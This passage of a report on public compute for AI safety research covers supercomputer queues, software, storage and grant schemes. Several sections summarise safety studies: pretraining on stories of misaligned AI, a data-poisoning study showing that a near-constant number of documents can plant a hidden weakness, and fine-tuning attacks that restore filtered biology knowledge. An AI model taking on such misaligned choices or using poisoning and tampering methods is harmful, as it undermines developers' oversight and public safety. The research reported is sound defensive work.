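Isambard-AI limits ordinary jobs to 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* explains that longer jobs would make it harder to fit in short ones and carry out maintenance. Most fine-tunes finish well within a day, but pretraining one of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models takes about 78 hours on 256 GPUs, so the team would have to split it into at least four jobs.

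Each job then has to continue from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser. BriCS's *Slurm Job Management* shows how to submit the jobs as a chain, so that each starts only after the previous one ends. If every job waits six hours to start, the run takes 102 hours instead of 78. Checkpoints also limit the work lost in a crash. If a job on 256 GPUs fails, a team that saves every hour loses at most 256 GPU-hours, while a team that saves only at the end of each job could lose more than 6,000.

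For smaller projects, the limits on the number of jobs matter more. Each user on the main part of Isambard-AI can run up to 256 jobs at once and have up to 512 running or waiting in total. The system rejects any jobs beyond that total, so a script that submits 1,000 short evaluations as separate jobs will fail partway through. The team could run several evaluations inside each job instead.

Slurm also reserves part of the project's budget for each job based on the time requested, according to BriCS's *Slurm* troubleshooting guide. In the sweep of 60 adapter fine-tunes described earlier, each run takes at most two and a quarter hours, including tests. If the team requests three hours per run, Slurm reserves 180 GPU-hours for the sweep, compared with 1,440 if the team leaves every request at 24 hours. The larger reservation could block other jobs near the end of an allocation, although each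 job's unused hours return to the budget when it finishes.

Teams also can't count on saving their hours for the end. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* asks projects to spread their use evenly and says that using a year's allocation in one month is unfair to others. Projects lose any unspent hours when they end.

### Two working days at two queue delays

The same queue affects different kinds of research very differently. In a hypothetical example, a team works from 9:00 to 17:30 on two days. Every job waits ten minutes on one day and six hours on the other.

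The first researcher submits all 60 adapter fine-tunes at 9:00, and each uses one GPU for two and a quarter hours. They finish at 11:25 with the short delay and at 17:15 with the long one. The long delay takes up most of the day, but the researcher can do other work and still has every result by evening. If only ten GPUs were free at a time, they would finish at 22:40 or at 4:30 the next morning, in both cases before the researcher came back to work.

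A second researcher is looking for the part of a model that represents deception. Each test takes 20 minutes on one GPU, and the researcher then needs 25 minutes to study the result and write the next test. If every test is a separate job, the researcher gets nine results by 16:50 with the short delay. With the long delay, the first result arrives at 15:20, and the second test, submitted at 15:45, doesn't start until 21:45.

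An interactive session avoids most of this waiting. The researcher queues once, gets a command line on a machine with a GPU, and keeps it between experiments.

| Work pattern | Ten-minute wait | Six-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 fine-tunes, submitted together | 60 results by 11:25 | 60 results by 17:15 |
| Interpretability, one job per test | 9 results by 16:50 | 1 result by 15:20 |
| Interpretability, one session | 11 results by 17:00 | 3 results by 16:50 |

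Isambard-AI has a separate pool of machines for short interactive work, so users don't have to wait in the main queue. A session can use up to 16 GPUs and lasts 30 minutes unless the researcher requests more time, up to eight hours. Each user can have only one session running and one waiting, and BriCS charges 1.5 times the normal rate.

An eight-hour session on one GPU uses 12 GPU-hours of the allocation, although the 11 experiments keep the GPU busy for less than four hours. Sessions on 65 working days would use 780 GPU-hours, about 8% of a full Gateway award. For most interpretability teams, the idle time would be worth accepting because the researcher's time is scarcer than the GPU-hours.

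If the interactive pool is full, a researcher could request an ordinary 18-hour session at 17:30 the evening before. With a six-hour delay, it would start at 23:30 and last through the next working day. But the GPU would be idle for nine and a half hours overnight, which is hard to justify on a busy shared machine.

### How long real queues are

BriCS doesn't give a typical wait for Isambard-AI. Its FAQ says queue times depend on how busy the system is, and users should treat Slurm's predicted start times as rough hints. For many jobs, Slurm makes no prediction at all. A UK team can measure waits during a Gateway project, and a US team can do the same with a start-up allocation on DeltaAI or Vista. The team should record waits separately for one GPU, one node and the largest job it plans to run, since a short wait for one GPU is a poor guide to the wait for 256.

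Simulations provide more figures, but these don't show how long anyone waited on a real machine. Zachariadis and colleagues asked UK operators for anonymised job records but couldn't get any on workable terms during their project. They instead used public records from Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University, covering June 2022 to May 2023, and ran these jobs on a simulated machine under several scheduling rules.

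The average simulated wait was two to five minutes, depending on the scheduling rule. But the jobs used only about a quarter of the simulated machine, so queues were usually short. To study a busier machine, the researchers generated artificial jobs with similar characteristics. In one test, the average wait was 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival and 81 to 84 minutes under better rules. Under another heavy workload, average waits were about six hours even with well-chosen weights.

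These tests support the conclusion that the choice of rule matters a good deal on a crowded machine but little on a lightly used one. The numbers are not forecasts for Isambard-AI, because the simulated machine had 38,400 ordinary processor cores rather than GPUs, and each result came from a single simulation run.

Another simulation shows why a researcher with a deadline shouldn't rely on the average wait. The team gave each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value. Running the jobs in order of arrival produced an average wait of 557 minutes, but only 341 finished on time. A schedule calculated with full knowledge of every job finished all 500 on time, even though the average wait nearly doubled to 1,055 minutes. No real scheduler has that knowledge, and the scientific values were invented.

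### What the people running the machines say

*FAIR-Compute* also draws on interviews with seven UK organisations, held between February and June 2026, including computing services, funders and the government division responsible for AIRR. Operators said that reviewing applications was a tighter constraint than hardware. At two services, IRIS and DiRAC, several months passed between the opening of a call and the award letters. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, considered about 67 applications per round and judged the science and the computing case separately.

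Operators estimated that an allocation review took 60 to 100 person-hours. If that covers a full round of 67 applications, reviewers spend about 1 to 1.5 hours on each. The study proposes a light, fast route for small requests. AIRR already has a similar route, Gateway, so the long cycles at IRIS and DiRAC are a poor guide to what an AI safety team will face at AIRR.

Zachariadis and colleagues also report from their interviews that batch systems give fair access and keep machines stable, but suit code development and cybersecurity work poorly. Interactive sessions suit such work better but tie up processors while the user is thinking. Most operators reserve a fixed part of the machine for each kind of work, and the researchers describe adjusting that split to demand as an unsolved problem.

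How much this matters depends on the operator. BriCS says it prioritizes fast access to small amounts of compute over keeping the whole machine busy, which is the right choice for early interpretability work. Queue times on a more conventional machine may make some safety experiments impractical.

The study's survey adds little. It had ten responses, six from people who run or support computing facilities and four from funders, policy staff and institutions. Respondents said users routinely overestimate how long their jobs will take. This is plausible, but the survey wasn't designed to sample users. The interviews are better evidence because the researchers relied mainly on claims that several organisations made independently. Neither source covers AI safety researchers specifically.

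### Software on Arm, AMD and Intel machines

A program that works on a laboratory's NVIDIA GPU may not start on Isambard-AI, even though it also has NVIDIA GPUs. Its GH200 chips combine GPUs with Arm processors, whereas most servers have x86 processors from Intel or AMD. Software compiled for x86 won't run on Arm. BriCS's *How Isambard works* warns that this includes many ready-made software environments and Docker images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs). Docker isn't available on Isambard-AI, so users convert their images for a similar tool called Apptainer.

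The main AI tools already have Arm versions. The table follows the installation advice in BriCS's *Machine Learning Packages*.

| Tool | Purpose | How to install it on Isambard-AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Training and running models | Standard installer, Conda or container | The standard installer needs version 2.6 or later |
| JAX | Training and running models | Standard installer or container | Few |
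| TensorFlow | Training and running models | Container | No other recommended route to GPU support |
| Flash-Attention | Faster training and inference | Conda or container | Slow to build from source |
| vLLM | Generating many answers quickly | The uv installer or a container | Sensitive to versions |

Installing vLLM takes particular care because it needs a matching version of PyTorch that can use the GPU, which has been awkward to get on Arm machines. A vLLM representative writing for PyTorch describes formally reporting the problem in August 2025, and NVIDIA and the software company Astral are working on a general fix. For now, it is safer to follow the supercomputer operator's installation instructions than vLLM's.

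Interpretability researchers often use TransformerLens or nnsight to read and change a model's activations, and SAELens to train sparse autoencoders. All three are mainly Python code built on PyTorch, so they should run on Isambard-AI once PyTorch and their other dependencies do. QLoRA is more likely to cause trouble, because it usually relies on bitsandbytes, a library with its own compiled GPU code. A team that needs QLoRA should test one short fine-tune before planning a sweep.

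The US machines Vista and DeltaAI also use GH200s, so a team that has adapted its software for one of these systems has done most of the work needed to run it on the others.

Zenith's AMD GPUs can't run CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, but AMD supplies an alternative called ROCm. PyTorch has a ROCm version that accepts most of the same commands, so ordinary fine-tuning and interpretability code may need few changes. JAX and vLLM also support some AMD GPUs. Custom CUDA code and less common libraries are harder to move, and a researcher may have to rewrite them or use a slower substitute.

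Dawn, Zenith's predecessor, used Intel GPUs. PyTorch treats these as a separate type of device, so code that specifies a CUDA device needs editing even if nothing else in it is specific to NVIDIA. Scripts written for Dawn will probably need checking again on Zenith.

A team with standard PyTorch code might lose a day or two to installation, and one with custom GPU code could lose weeks, though these are guesses. On a three-month award of 10,000 GPU-hours, each lost week is equivalent to about 770 GPU-hours. If possible, a team should test its software on a rented GPU of the same type before applying.

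It should also run each comparison on one kind of chip, because different chips can produce slightly different arithmetic results, which a researcher could mistake for a difference between the models.

### Notebooks and repeated questions to one model

Many researchers like to work in notebooks, which mix code, results and notes in a web browser. Isambard-AI offers notebooks through JupyterHub. The user fills in a form and JupyterHub requests a GPU from Slurm, so a notebook has to wait for hardware like any other job.

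Hosting a model is harder because a shared machine isn't designed to keep a program running for months. BriCS's *Distributed vLLM Inference* shows how to host GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, inside a four-hour job on four GPUs. Other programs can then query it much as they would query a company's API. In a test with up to 512 questions in progress at once, the model generated about 17,900 tokens per second.

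This works well for large batches. At that speed, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 93 minutes and use just over six GPU-hours. A safety team could generate the test answers for many fine-tuned models in an afternoon if it had prepared the questions in advance.

It works less well for a researcher who asks a question every few minutes. The four GPUs use up the award at the same rate when idle, and running them continuously for three months would use 8,760 GPU-hours, or 88% of a full Gateway award. BriCS notes that this model also fits on one GPU, which would reduce the total to about 2,190 GPU-hours. The 24-hour limit would still force the team to requeue and restart the model at least once a day. If the next job ran on a different machine, the team would also need to give its other programs a new address.

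vLLM is built mainly to return answers quickly, and an interpretability researcher usually needs the activations too. Loading the model in an interactive session is often simpler. Another option is a shared service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts open-weight models so that researchers can inspect them remotely.

### Help from staff

Researchers on Isambard-AI install and maintain their own software. BriCS provides guides and fixes faults in its service, but its staff don't install applications for users or help them run their own programs. Only members of an active project can submit helpdesk requests.

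The centre lets project leaders invite outside support staff, such as a university's research software engineers, which is an advantage for university teams. A small non-profit may have nobody to invite, and would probably get more help from the dedicated support team on the Center for AI Safety's donor-funded cluster. Zachariadis and colleagues found the same divide more generally. Early-career researchers with neither an established project leader nor local software support faced the greatest barriers.

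AI coding assistants can fill part of the gap. BriCS offers them instructions on how Isambard works, but it has also seen popular models give advice that breaks its acceptable-use policy. Someone on the team needs to understand the commands, because the user is responsible for whatever the assistant runs, and a bad script on a shared machine could disrupt other people's work or lead to the user losing their account.

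### Storage and the end of the project

Isambard-AI has enough storage for most interpretability projects if the team puts its data in the right place. BriCS's *Storage spaces* gives the limits:

| Area | Intended use | Capacity | Maximum number of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Settings, scripts and small results | 100 GiB per user | Not stated |
| Scratch | Temporary working data | 5 TiB per user | 1 million |
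| Project | Data shared by the team | 200 TiB per project | 50 million |

The 8.2 TB of activations in the earlier sparse autoencoder example is about 7.5 TiB, which is too much for one user's scratch area but less than 4% of the project area. The limit on the number of files could still be a problem. If a researcher saved each 1,000 tokens' activations in a separate file, a billion tokens would produce a million files and reach the scratch limit. Larger files avoid this and are usually faster to read.

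Checkpoints take less space. A checkpoint of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, including the optimiser state, takes about 97 GB at 14 bytes per parameter, so one user's scratch area could hold more than 50. The home area could barely hold one, and a full home area can prevent the user from logging in.

BriCS keeps no backups, so a deleted file is gone unless the team has its own copy. Adapters, trained autoencoders, code and test results are usually small enough to copy elsewhere every day. Activations are much larger, but the team can recompute them if it still has the model, the text and some GPU time.

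BriCS gives conflicting information about what happens when a project ends. Its storage page says members lose access on the end date and the remaining data will be deleted, while its FAQ allows 30 days to copy files. Even if the 30 days apply, the team can no longer run jobs and has to copy everything through a login machine, where each session gets one processor core and 4 GiB of memory.

Large transfers therefore need to happen while the project is active. Copying 8.2 TB at 100 MB per second takes about 23 hours, just within the limit for one job. The job also has to reserve at least one GPU, even though copying doesn't use it, so the transfer takes about 23 GPU-hours from the project's allocation. A team should keep that much in reserve and finish at least a week early, in case the transfer fails or the job has to queue. If the team has another active project on Isambard-AI, it can run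 the copy from that project after the first one ends.

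## Safety research that has used public machines

Safety researchers have run large experiments on public supercomputers, including pretraining language models. Paper acknowledgements and operators' web pages confirm four such projects, three in Bristol and one through the NAIRR Pilot, though these sources may miss others. None of the four is mainly about interpretability, but the US government also funds a service built for that work, the National Deep Inference Fabric.

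### Stories about AI in the training data

The best-documented case is the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues. Three of the six researchers worked at Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge. The team tested whether training a language model on text about misbehaving AI systems teaches it to misbehave. They used other language models to generate almost 15 million documents, including fake news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI system faces a temptation and either gives in or resists. They trained one model with extra stories of misaligned AI and another with extra stories of aligned AI. In each case, the extra stories made up about 1% of the text. They compared these models with one trained on ordinary web text and another trained on text with most discussion of AI removed.

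The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the system's own values. The team generated stories to match 2,671 questions drawn from articles, blog posts and podcasts. It generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those questions tested whether the effect spread beyond the situations in the stories.

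| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence on bad stories is much weaker. Random answers would score 50%, so the change from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the model came to firmly prefer misbehaving, and the score on the textbook questions didn't change. After the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on extra bad stories gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. Bad stories did cause a lasting increase in misaligned answers when the team added them late in training.

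The University of Bristol, which operates Isambard-AI, describes the result less cautiously. Its *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, which presents ten projects from the machine's first year, says that bad role models "did indeed produce misaligned behaviours like deception and power-seeking". The AI models only chose between written answers, though, so they had no opportunity to deceive anyone or acquire power.

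The most useful result for other researchers may be that the good stories also work when a developer adds them only in the final 1 billion tokens. With stories making up half of those tokens, the finished assistant gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories were used throughout pretraining. If compute scales with tokens, that last step takes about 36 GPU-hours (20,000 ÷ 550), plus the assistant training. A team could therefore follow up this part of the study with a small award if it started from the models that Tice and colleagues released. The stories lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, but Tice and colleagues could not tell how much of that was chance because they trained each model only once.

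### What Geodesic's work cost, and who paid

The baseline model came from an earlier project, so the main comparison needed only three new full-length training runs. These took about 20,000 GPU-hours each, or roughly 60,000 in total. The team estimated $35,000 per run, so a donor would have paid about $105,000 for all three, not counting the smaller experiments.

The acknowledgements list Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing as sources of the compute, but not how much each contributed or how Geodesic got access. A single Gateway award would not have been enough, because UKRI caps those at 10,000 GPU-hours, half of what one run needs. Geodesic could plausibly have used AISI's reserved share of the machine. One of the researchers works at AISI, and the University of Bristol describes the study as a joint project, but neither fact proves that access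 came this way.

Sixty thousand GPU-hours is only about 0.13% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Among the other projects in the ten stories, a University College London team building language models for Welsh, Irish and other languages used over 500,000 GPU-hours, and a company working on dementia received a million through Sovereign AI.

This line of research still needed other funding despite free compute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a later study of adding alignment text towards the end of training, had grants from AISI's Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving.

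### A mostly private project with a public part

*Deep Ignorance*, the earlier project that supplied Geodesic's baseline, used public compute for only one part of its work. Researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, asked whether a developer can make an open-weight model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who downloads the model can undo that with a little fine-tuning. Adding knowledge that the model never learned should be harder.

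The researchers chose to filter out biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter first used a list of 6,178 terms to flag suspicious documents, and a small language model then checked whether they really covered the unwanted topics. Running both stages over all the training data would add less than 1% to the compute needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

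They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Language models could often guess the right answer from the options alone, so the researchers also reported results for 868 questions that were harder to guess. The unfiltered model got 43% of these right and the strictly filtered model got 35%, while random guessing would give 25%. Filtering did not visibly reduce the models' general abilities.

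The experiments on Isambard tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could continue past 10,000 steps, though good data for such an attack may be expensive to collect. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that appeared in its prompt, and combining fine-tuning with information in the prompt defeated every defence.

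The acknowledgements list a different source of compute for each part of the work. The tampering experiments ran on "the Isambard compute cluster", which almost certainly means Isambard-AI. The filters were developed on GPUs that CoreWeave, a cloud company, had donated to EleutherAI. All the pretraining was done under the $476,000 contract mentioned earlier and took about 15,600 GPU-hours per model.

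The public part was probably by far the smallest. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about 11 GPU-hours, scaling down from Tice and colleagues' runs (20,000 × 0.3 ÷ 550). Fine-tuning is often less efficient, so 40 GPU-hours is a safer figure. At that rate, running the longest attack once on each of the 11 models the team tested would take about 440 GPU-hours. Trying different attack settings would multiply that, but matching the compute for one pretrained model would still take 35 such rounds.

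*Deep Ignorance* is a better example of private money complementing public compute than of public compute replacing private money. A private contract paid for a baseline model, which the team released, so Geodesic had one fewer model to pretrain on a public machine.

### AISI's study of poisoned training data

AISI has also used Isambard-AI for its own research. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs about the same number of malicious documents to plant a hidden weakness in a language model even as the model and its training data grow. Developers had assumed that the quantity of clean data would protect large models from such attacks.

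AISI worked on the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The University of Bristol says the study used Isambard-AI but doesn't give the GPU-hours. The largest models had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, Tice and colleagues' 20,000 GPU-hours per run implies about 17,800 for each of these models. The study also needed models of other sizes, so its total was probably much higher. AISI presumably used its guaranteed share of AIRR rather than competing in an open call.

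AISI staff took part in all three Bristol projects. They led the poisoning study and made up seven of the ten researchers on *Deep Ignorance* and one of the six on Geodesic's paper. These cases are good evidence that Isambard-AI can handle serious safety experiments, but little evidence about whether a university group or charity with no connection to AISI could get the same access.

### Language-model safety in NAIRR's first awards

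Some of the first 35 NAIRR awards, made in May 2024, seem to have gone to safety research. The call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists "language model safety and security" first among the topics. It doesn't identify the projects under that heading, and its other examples include permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests.

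One project clearly counts as safety research if safety includes robustness. Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, received 20,000 hours on Delta, the Illinois supercomputer, to study compressed language models. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, for example by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A compressed model may do as well as the original on standard tests but be less reliable or more biased in ways those tests don't detect. NCSA, the centre that runs Delta, later reported that Utah doctoral students were also using its newer machine, DeltaAI, to check the accuracy, robustness and trustworthiness of such models.

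The award was generous for this kind of work. The NAIRR Pilot expected projects at that time to finish within six months (*NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*), and 20,000 GPU-hours would run between four and five GPUs continuously for that long. The research also suits a batch queue, since a team can compress several models in several ways and submit all the tests together.

Srikumar's project is much less relevant than the three Bristol studies to the long-term risks that many safety donors care about. A donor who wants to prevent AI systems from deceiving their developers would probably not have paid for the project, in which case the award saved that donor no money.

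### How the National Deep Inference Fabric runs an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on public GPUs and lets many researchers experiment on them remotely for free, rather than awarding GPU-hours. NSF funds it, and Northeastern University develops it on NCSA's Delta. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the software researchers use to send work to it.

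Suppose a researcher thinks that the 40th layer of a model records whether a statement is true. To test this, she could run the model on a false statement, replace the activations at that layer with those from a true statement, and see whether the model's answer changes. With NDIF, the experiment runs as follows:

1. She writes the steps in Python on her own computer, using nearly the same commands as in PyTorch.
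2. NNsight doesn't carry out the steps immediately. It records them as an intervention graph, which is a list of operations and the order in which they depend on one another.
3. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF, which runs the model and carries out her operations when it reaches the right layer.
4. NDIF sends back the results she asked to save, such as the probability of each answer.

The model stays on the supercomputer, and a researcher's laptop needs no GPU. According to the project page for *NNsight and NDIF*, researchers can read the model's parameters, activations and gradients.

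The same code also runs on a researcher's own hardware, so she can find her mistakes on a small model before sending the finished experiment to a model hundreds of times larger. For people who prefer not to write code, NDIF's *The Fabric* offers a browser tool called Workbench.

### Which models NDIF offers

In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed four models: Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older and much smaller GPT-J, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* also mentions smaller versions of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models. The selection changes, so researchers should check the service's status page before planning around a particular model.

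NDIF helps most with the largest Llama model. Its 405 billion parameters take up about 810 GB at two bytes each, so it needs at least six H200s, or in practice a machine with eight. Running eight GPUs for a year takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $140,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Few interpretability projects could justify that expense on their own, but it is reasonable when dozens of teams share one copy of the model.

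All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, which matters little for a study of how language models store facts but does matter for a study of how the latest models behave. NDIF can also load other models on request, including copies saved partway through training, so a researcher who needs a newer open-weight model can ask for it before looking for GPUs elsewhere.

### The part of the interactive problem that NDIF solves

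NDIF avoids most of the queuing and idle GPU time that interpretability researchers face on a shared supercomputer, because users don't reserve GPUs. A request may need the model for only a fraction of a second, and the service can run other people's requests while a researcher studies her results. She also doesn't have to wait for hundreds of gigabytes of parameters to load before each session.

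NDIF is a good replacement for donor-funded compute in the common case where a team wants to run many short tests on a well-known open-weight model. It is much less useful for other safety work. A team that wants to fine-tune 60 models, or train a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens, needs its own GPUs for hours at a time. Downloading terabytes of activations is also impractical, so users are better off doing their calculations on NDIF's servers and downloading only the results. NDIF also can't give researchers access to the internals of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

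NDIF is easier to access than most public compute because it doesn't require a proposal. But it offers its NSF-funded machines only to users with an American affiliation or collaborator. A researcher at a British university could work with a colleague in the United States, or install NNsight on Isambard-AI and queue for a GPU there. An independent researcher would first need to find an American collaborator.

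### Estimating safety's share of the awards

Any estimate of how much public compute goes to safety depends on what counts as a safety project. A sensible rule is to include a project if it mainly studies how an AI model could cause harm, or how people could detect or prevent that harm. This covers alignment, robustness, misuse and the interpretability of general-purpose models. It excludes projects that use AI for some other purpose, even if the researchers promise to use it responsibly.

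The rule matters because many projects use the same words as safety research. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three of the first NAIRR awards, which cover "trustworthy AI for science," climate research and simulations. The word "trustworthy" is not enough to count the first as safety research. One of Bristol's ten stories is about a cancer-detection system that explains its reasoning to doctors, which is valuable medical research but not safety research.

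By this rule, two of the ten Bristol stories are safety projects, Geodesic's and AISI's. The university chose the ten to show the machine's range, so they can't be used to estimate the share of AIRR's projects that are about safety. The three confirmed safety projects are 0.3% of the roughly 1,000 that Isambard-AI has supported, but the true share must be higher, since many projects haven't published yet and others get no publicity. A few per cent seems plausible given how strongly the recent calls favoured other sciences, but this is a guess.

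At least one of the 35 projects in NAIRR's first round, or 3%, is a confirmed safety project. A funder could get a better estimate because the pilot publishes the title and abstract of every project it supports. Its front page listed more than 670 research projects and 67 classroom awards in March 2026, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. Two people could separately apply the rule to 100 research abstracts chosen at random. If five qualified, the true share would probably lie between 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to show whether NAIRR is a major source of compute for the field.

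Safety research's share of projects can differ greatly from its share of compute. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects had used about 100,000 GPU-hours since the start of 2025, an average of roughly 1,700 each. Geodesic's three main training runs would equal 60% of that total. A count of safety projects should therefore also record the size of each award.

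### The projects that leave no trace

All this evidence comes from teams that got compute and finished something. Teams whose applications failed, or that gave up after months in a queue, don't publish papers acknowledging the programme. Suppose 20 safety teams apply to a programme, eight get compute and five publish. A search of acknowledgements would find five successful projects and no failures, the same result as if only five teams had applied and all had published.

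NAIRR's first round turned down either 15 or 50 well-reviewed projects for lack of resources. MeriTalk's report mentions 50 well-reviewed projects but leaves it unclear whether they include the 35 winners. Some of the rejected projects were probably about safety, since the call was specifically for safe and trustworthy AI, but the pilot's public list contains only winners.

Britain has the same problem. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, so some applicants must have received less than they asked for, or nothing. The university doesn't say how many of them worked on safety. Researchers who were ineligible, or who expected to be rejected and never applied, don't appear even in the programmes' own records.

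The record also misses some successes. Isambard-AI has been fully open only since July 2025, and a team that began a long project then may still be writing it up. Some researchers forget to acknowledge their compute, or thank an institution without naming the machine. The published cases are therefore too few and too selective to measure how often safety research succeeds on public machines.

Even a complete list of projects wouldn't give the displacement share, because acknowledgements don't show what a team would have done without the award. Geodesic might have persuaded a donor to pay $105,000 for its training runs, in which case public compute saved that donor the money. If it would have run a smaller study instead, the award made better research possible but saved donors nothing. Funders could learn more by asking their own grantees which public programmes they applied to, when they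 heard back, and what they would have done if the answer had been different.

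## Schemes that pool government and donor money

Governments can also support safety research through pooled funds. A public body runs the fund, donors and companies contribute to it, and researchers receive cash and commercial cloud credits rather than time on a government supercomputer. The main example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025. In two American schemes, NSF's regional hubs and New York's Empire AI, donors instead help buy the machines.

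### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The fund began with just over £15 million. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government listed the fund's founding backers, including public bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UKRI, philanthropies and investors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Safe AI Fund, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several others joined in February 2026. New money of £12 million brought the total to £27 million.

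Only two backers seem to have published what they gave. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. OpenAI's cash grant was $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, or about a fifth of the £27 million fund. AISI hasn't said whether that total includes the AWS credits, or how much came from the British government and from each philanthropy.

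This is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the original £15 million at about $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the previous year. But the sum is tiny compared with what the AI companies backing the scheme spend on development. Technology journalist Tom Quinn questioned in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* whether safety funding on this scale could keep up.

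### What a grant covers

Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the backers were willing to consider larger ones. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the fund pays all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries and cloud computing, so a non-profit doesn't have to pay a share of them itself, as it does under AIRR's subsidy rule.

The larger pretraining study described earlier currently has no obvious route through AIRR, but it would have fitted easily within these limits. Its 100,000 GPU-hours would cost about £200,000 at an assumed £2 each, leaving up to £800,000 for staff and other expenses. The fund suits very small projects less well. A sweep of 60 adapter fine-tunes would use only about £800 of compute, so it would make sense only as part of a longer programme that included a researcher's salary.

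The guidance rules out a budget line for contingencies, so an applicant who expects exploratory runs and failures to triple the compute bill has to list that work as planned experiments and justify it.

Cash also arrives late, because AISI pays monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its milestones. It pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A team that spends £20,000 on cloud GPUs in its first month must therefore already have the money. A university can usually manage that, but a small non-profit might need a loan or a second donor. Credits avoid the problem because the team never receives a bill for the computing they cover.

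The package can include API credits for testing closed models, which AIRR doesn't offer. Teams could also ask for dedicated hardware if their work raised security or safety concerns. That would suit researchers who deliberately train harmful models and don't want to keep them on a shared machine.

### Who could apply

AISI opened the first round to researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world, subject to financial and legal checks. These eligibility rules are much broader than those of NAIRR or AIRR. A team in Oman, for example, could apply without an American or British partner.

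The rules were less favourable to people without an employer. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. PhD students could take part but couldn't lead unless the university employed them. AISI welcomed independent researchers and said they would usually be paired with an organisation to manage the money, but it decided these matches case by case and didn't guarantee a host.

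For-profit companies could apply too, although some would receive venture capital instead of a grant and give up shares in return. A start-up founder who only needs GPU time would probably find AIRR's Rapid Access route cheaper, since the government takes no shares.

### From the call to usable credits

AISI planned a fairly quick first round. The table combines the dates in AISI's *How to apply* with the date it announced the awards. The start dates are estimates, based on the one to two weeks AISI allowed for signing the agreement and the two weeks after that for a first meeting.

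| Step | Date | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July 2025 | 42 before |
| Deadline for short applications | 10 September 2025 | 0 |
| Result of first stage | 17 September 2025 | 7 |
| Deadline for full applications | 15 October 2025 | 35 |
| Planned decisions | 5 to 19 November 2025 | 56 to 70 |
| Planned start of projects | 26 November to 17 December 2025 | 77 to 98 |
| Announcement of awards | 20 February 2026 | 163 |

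Under this plan, a team would have waited 11 to 14 weeks from the first deadline to the start of its project. That is longer than the wait for Gateway but a little shorter than the worst case for a full NAIRR request.

The announcement came three months after the last planned decision date. Some winners may have heard privately earlier, but others probably didn't, because OpenAI said its February grant would let the current round fund more projects that had already passed review. A team that heard on 20 February and took four weeks to sign and start would have begun work about 27 weeks after the deadline, or 33 weeks after the call opened. Most of the projects in Hao and colleagues' survey took less time than that.

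Even these figures may not include the wait for credits. In August 2025 AISI told applicants that it would explain later how it would allocate credits, and it doesn't seem to have published the process or said when the first grantee could use them. Once a team has credits, it can rent a machine when it needs one instead of waiting in a batch queue. But applicants should have another source of compute for early experiments, because getting credits takes months.

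### The second round and the amount of compute

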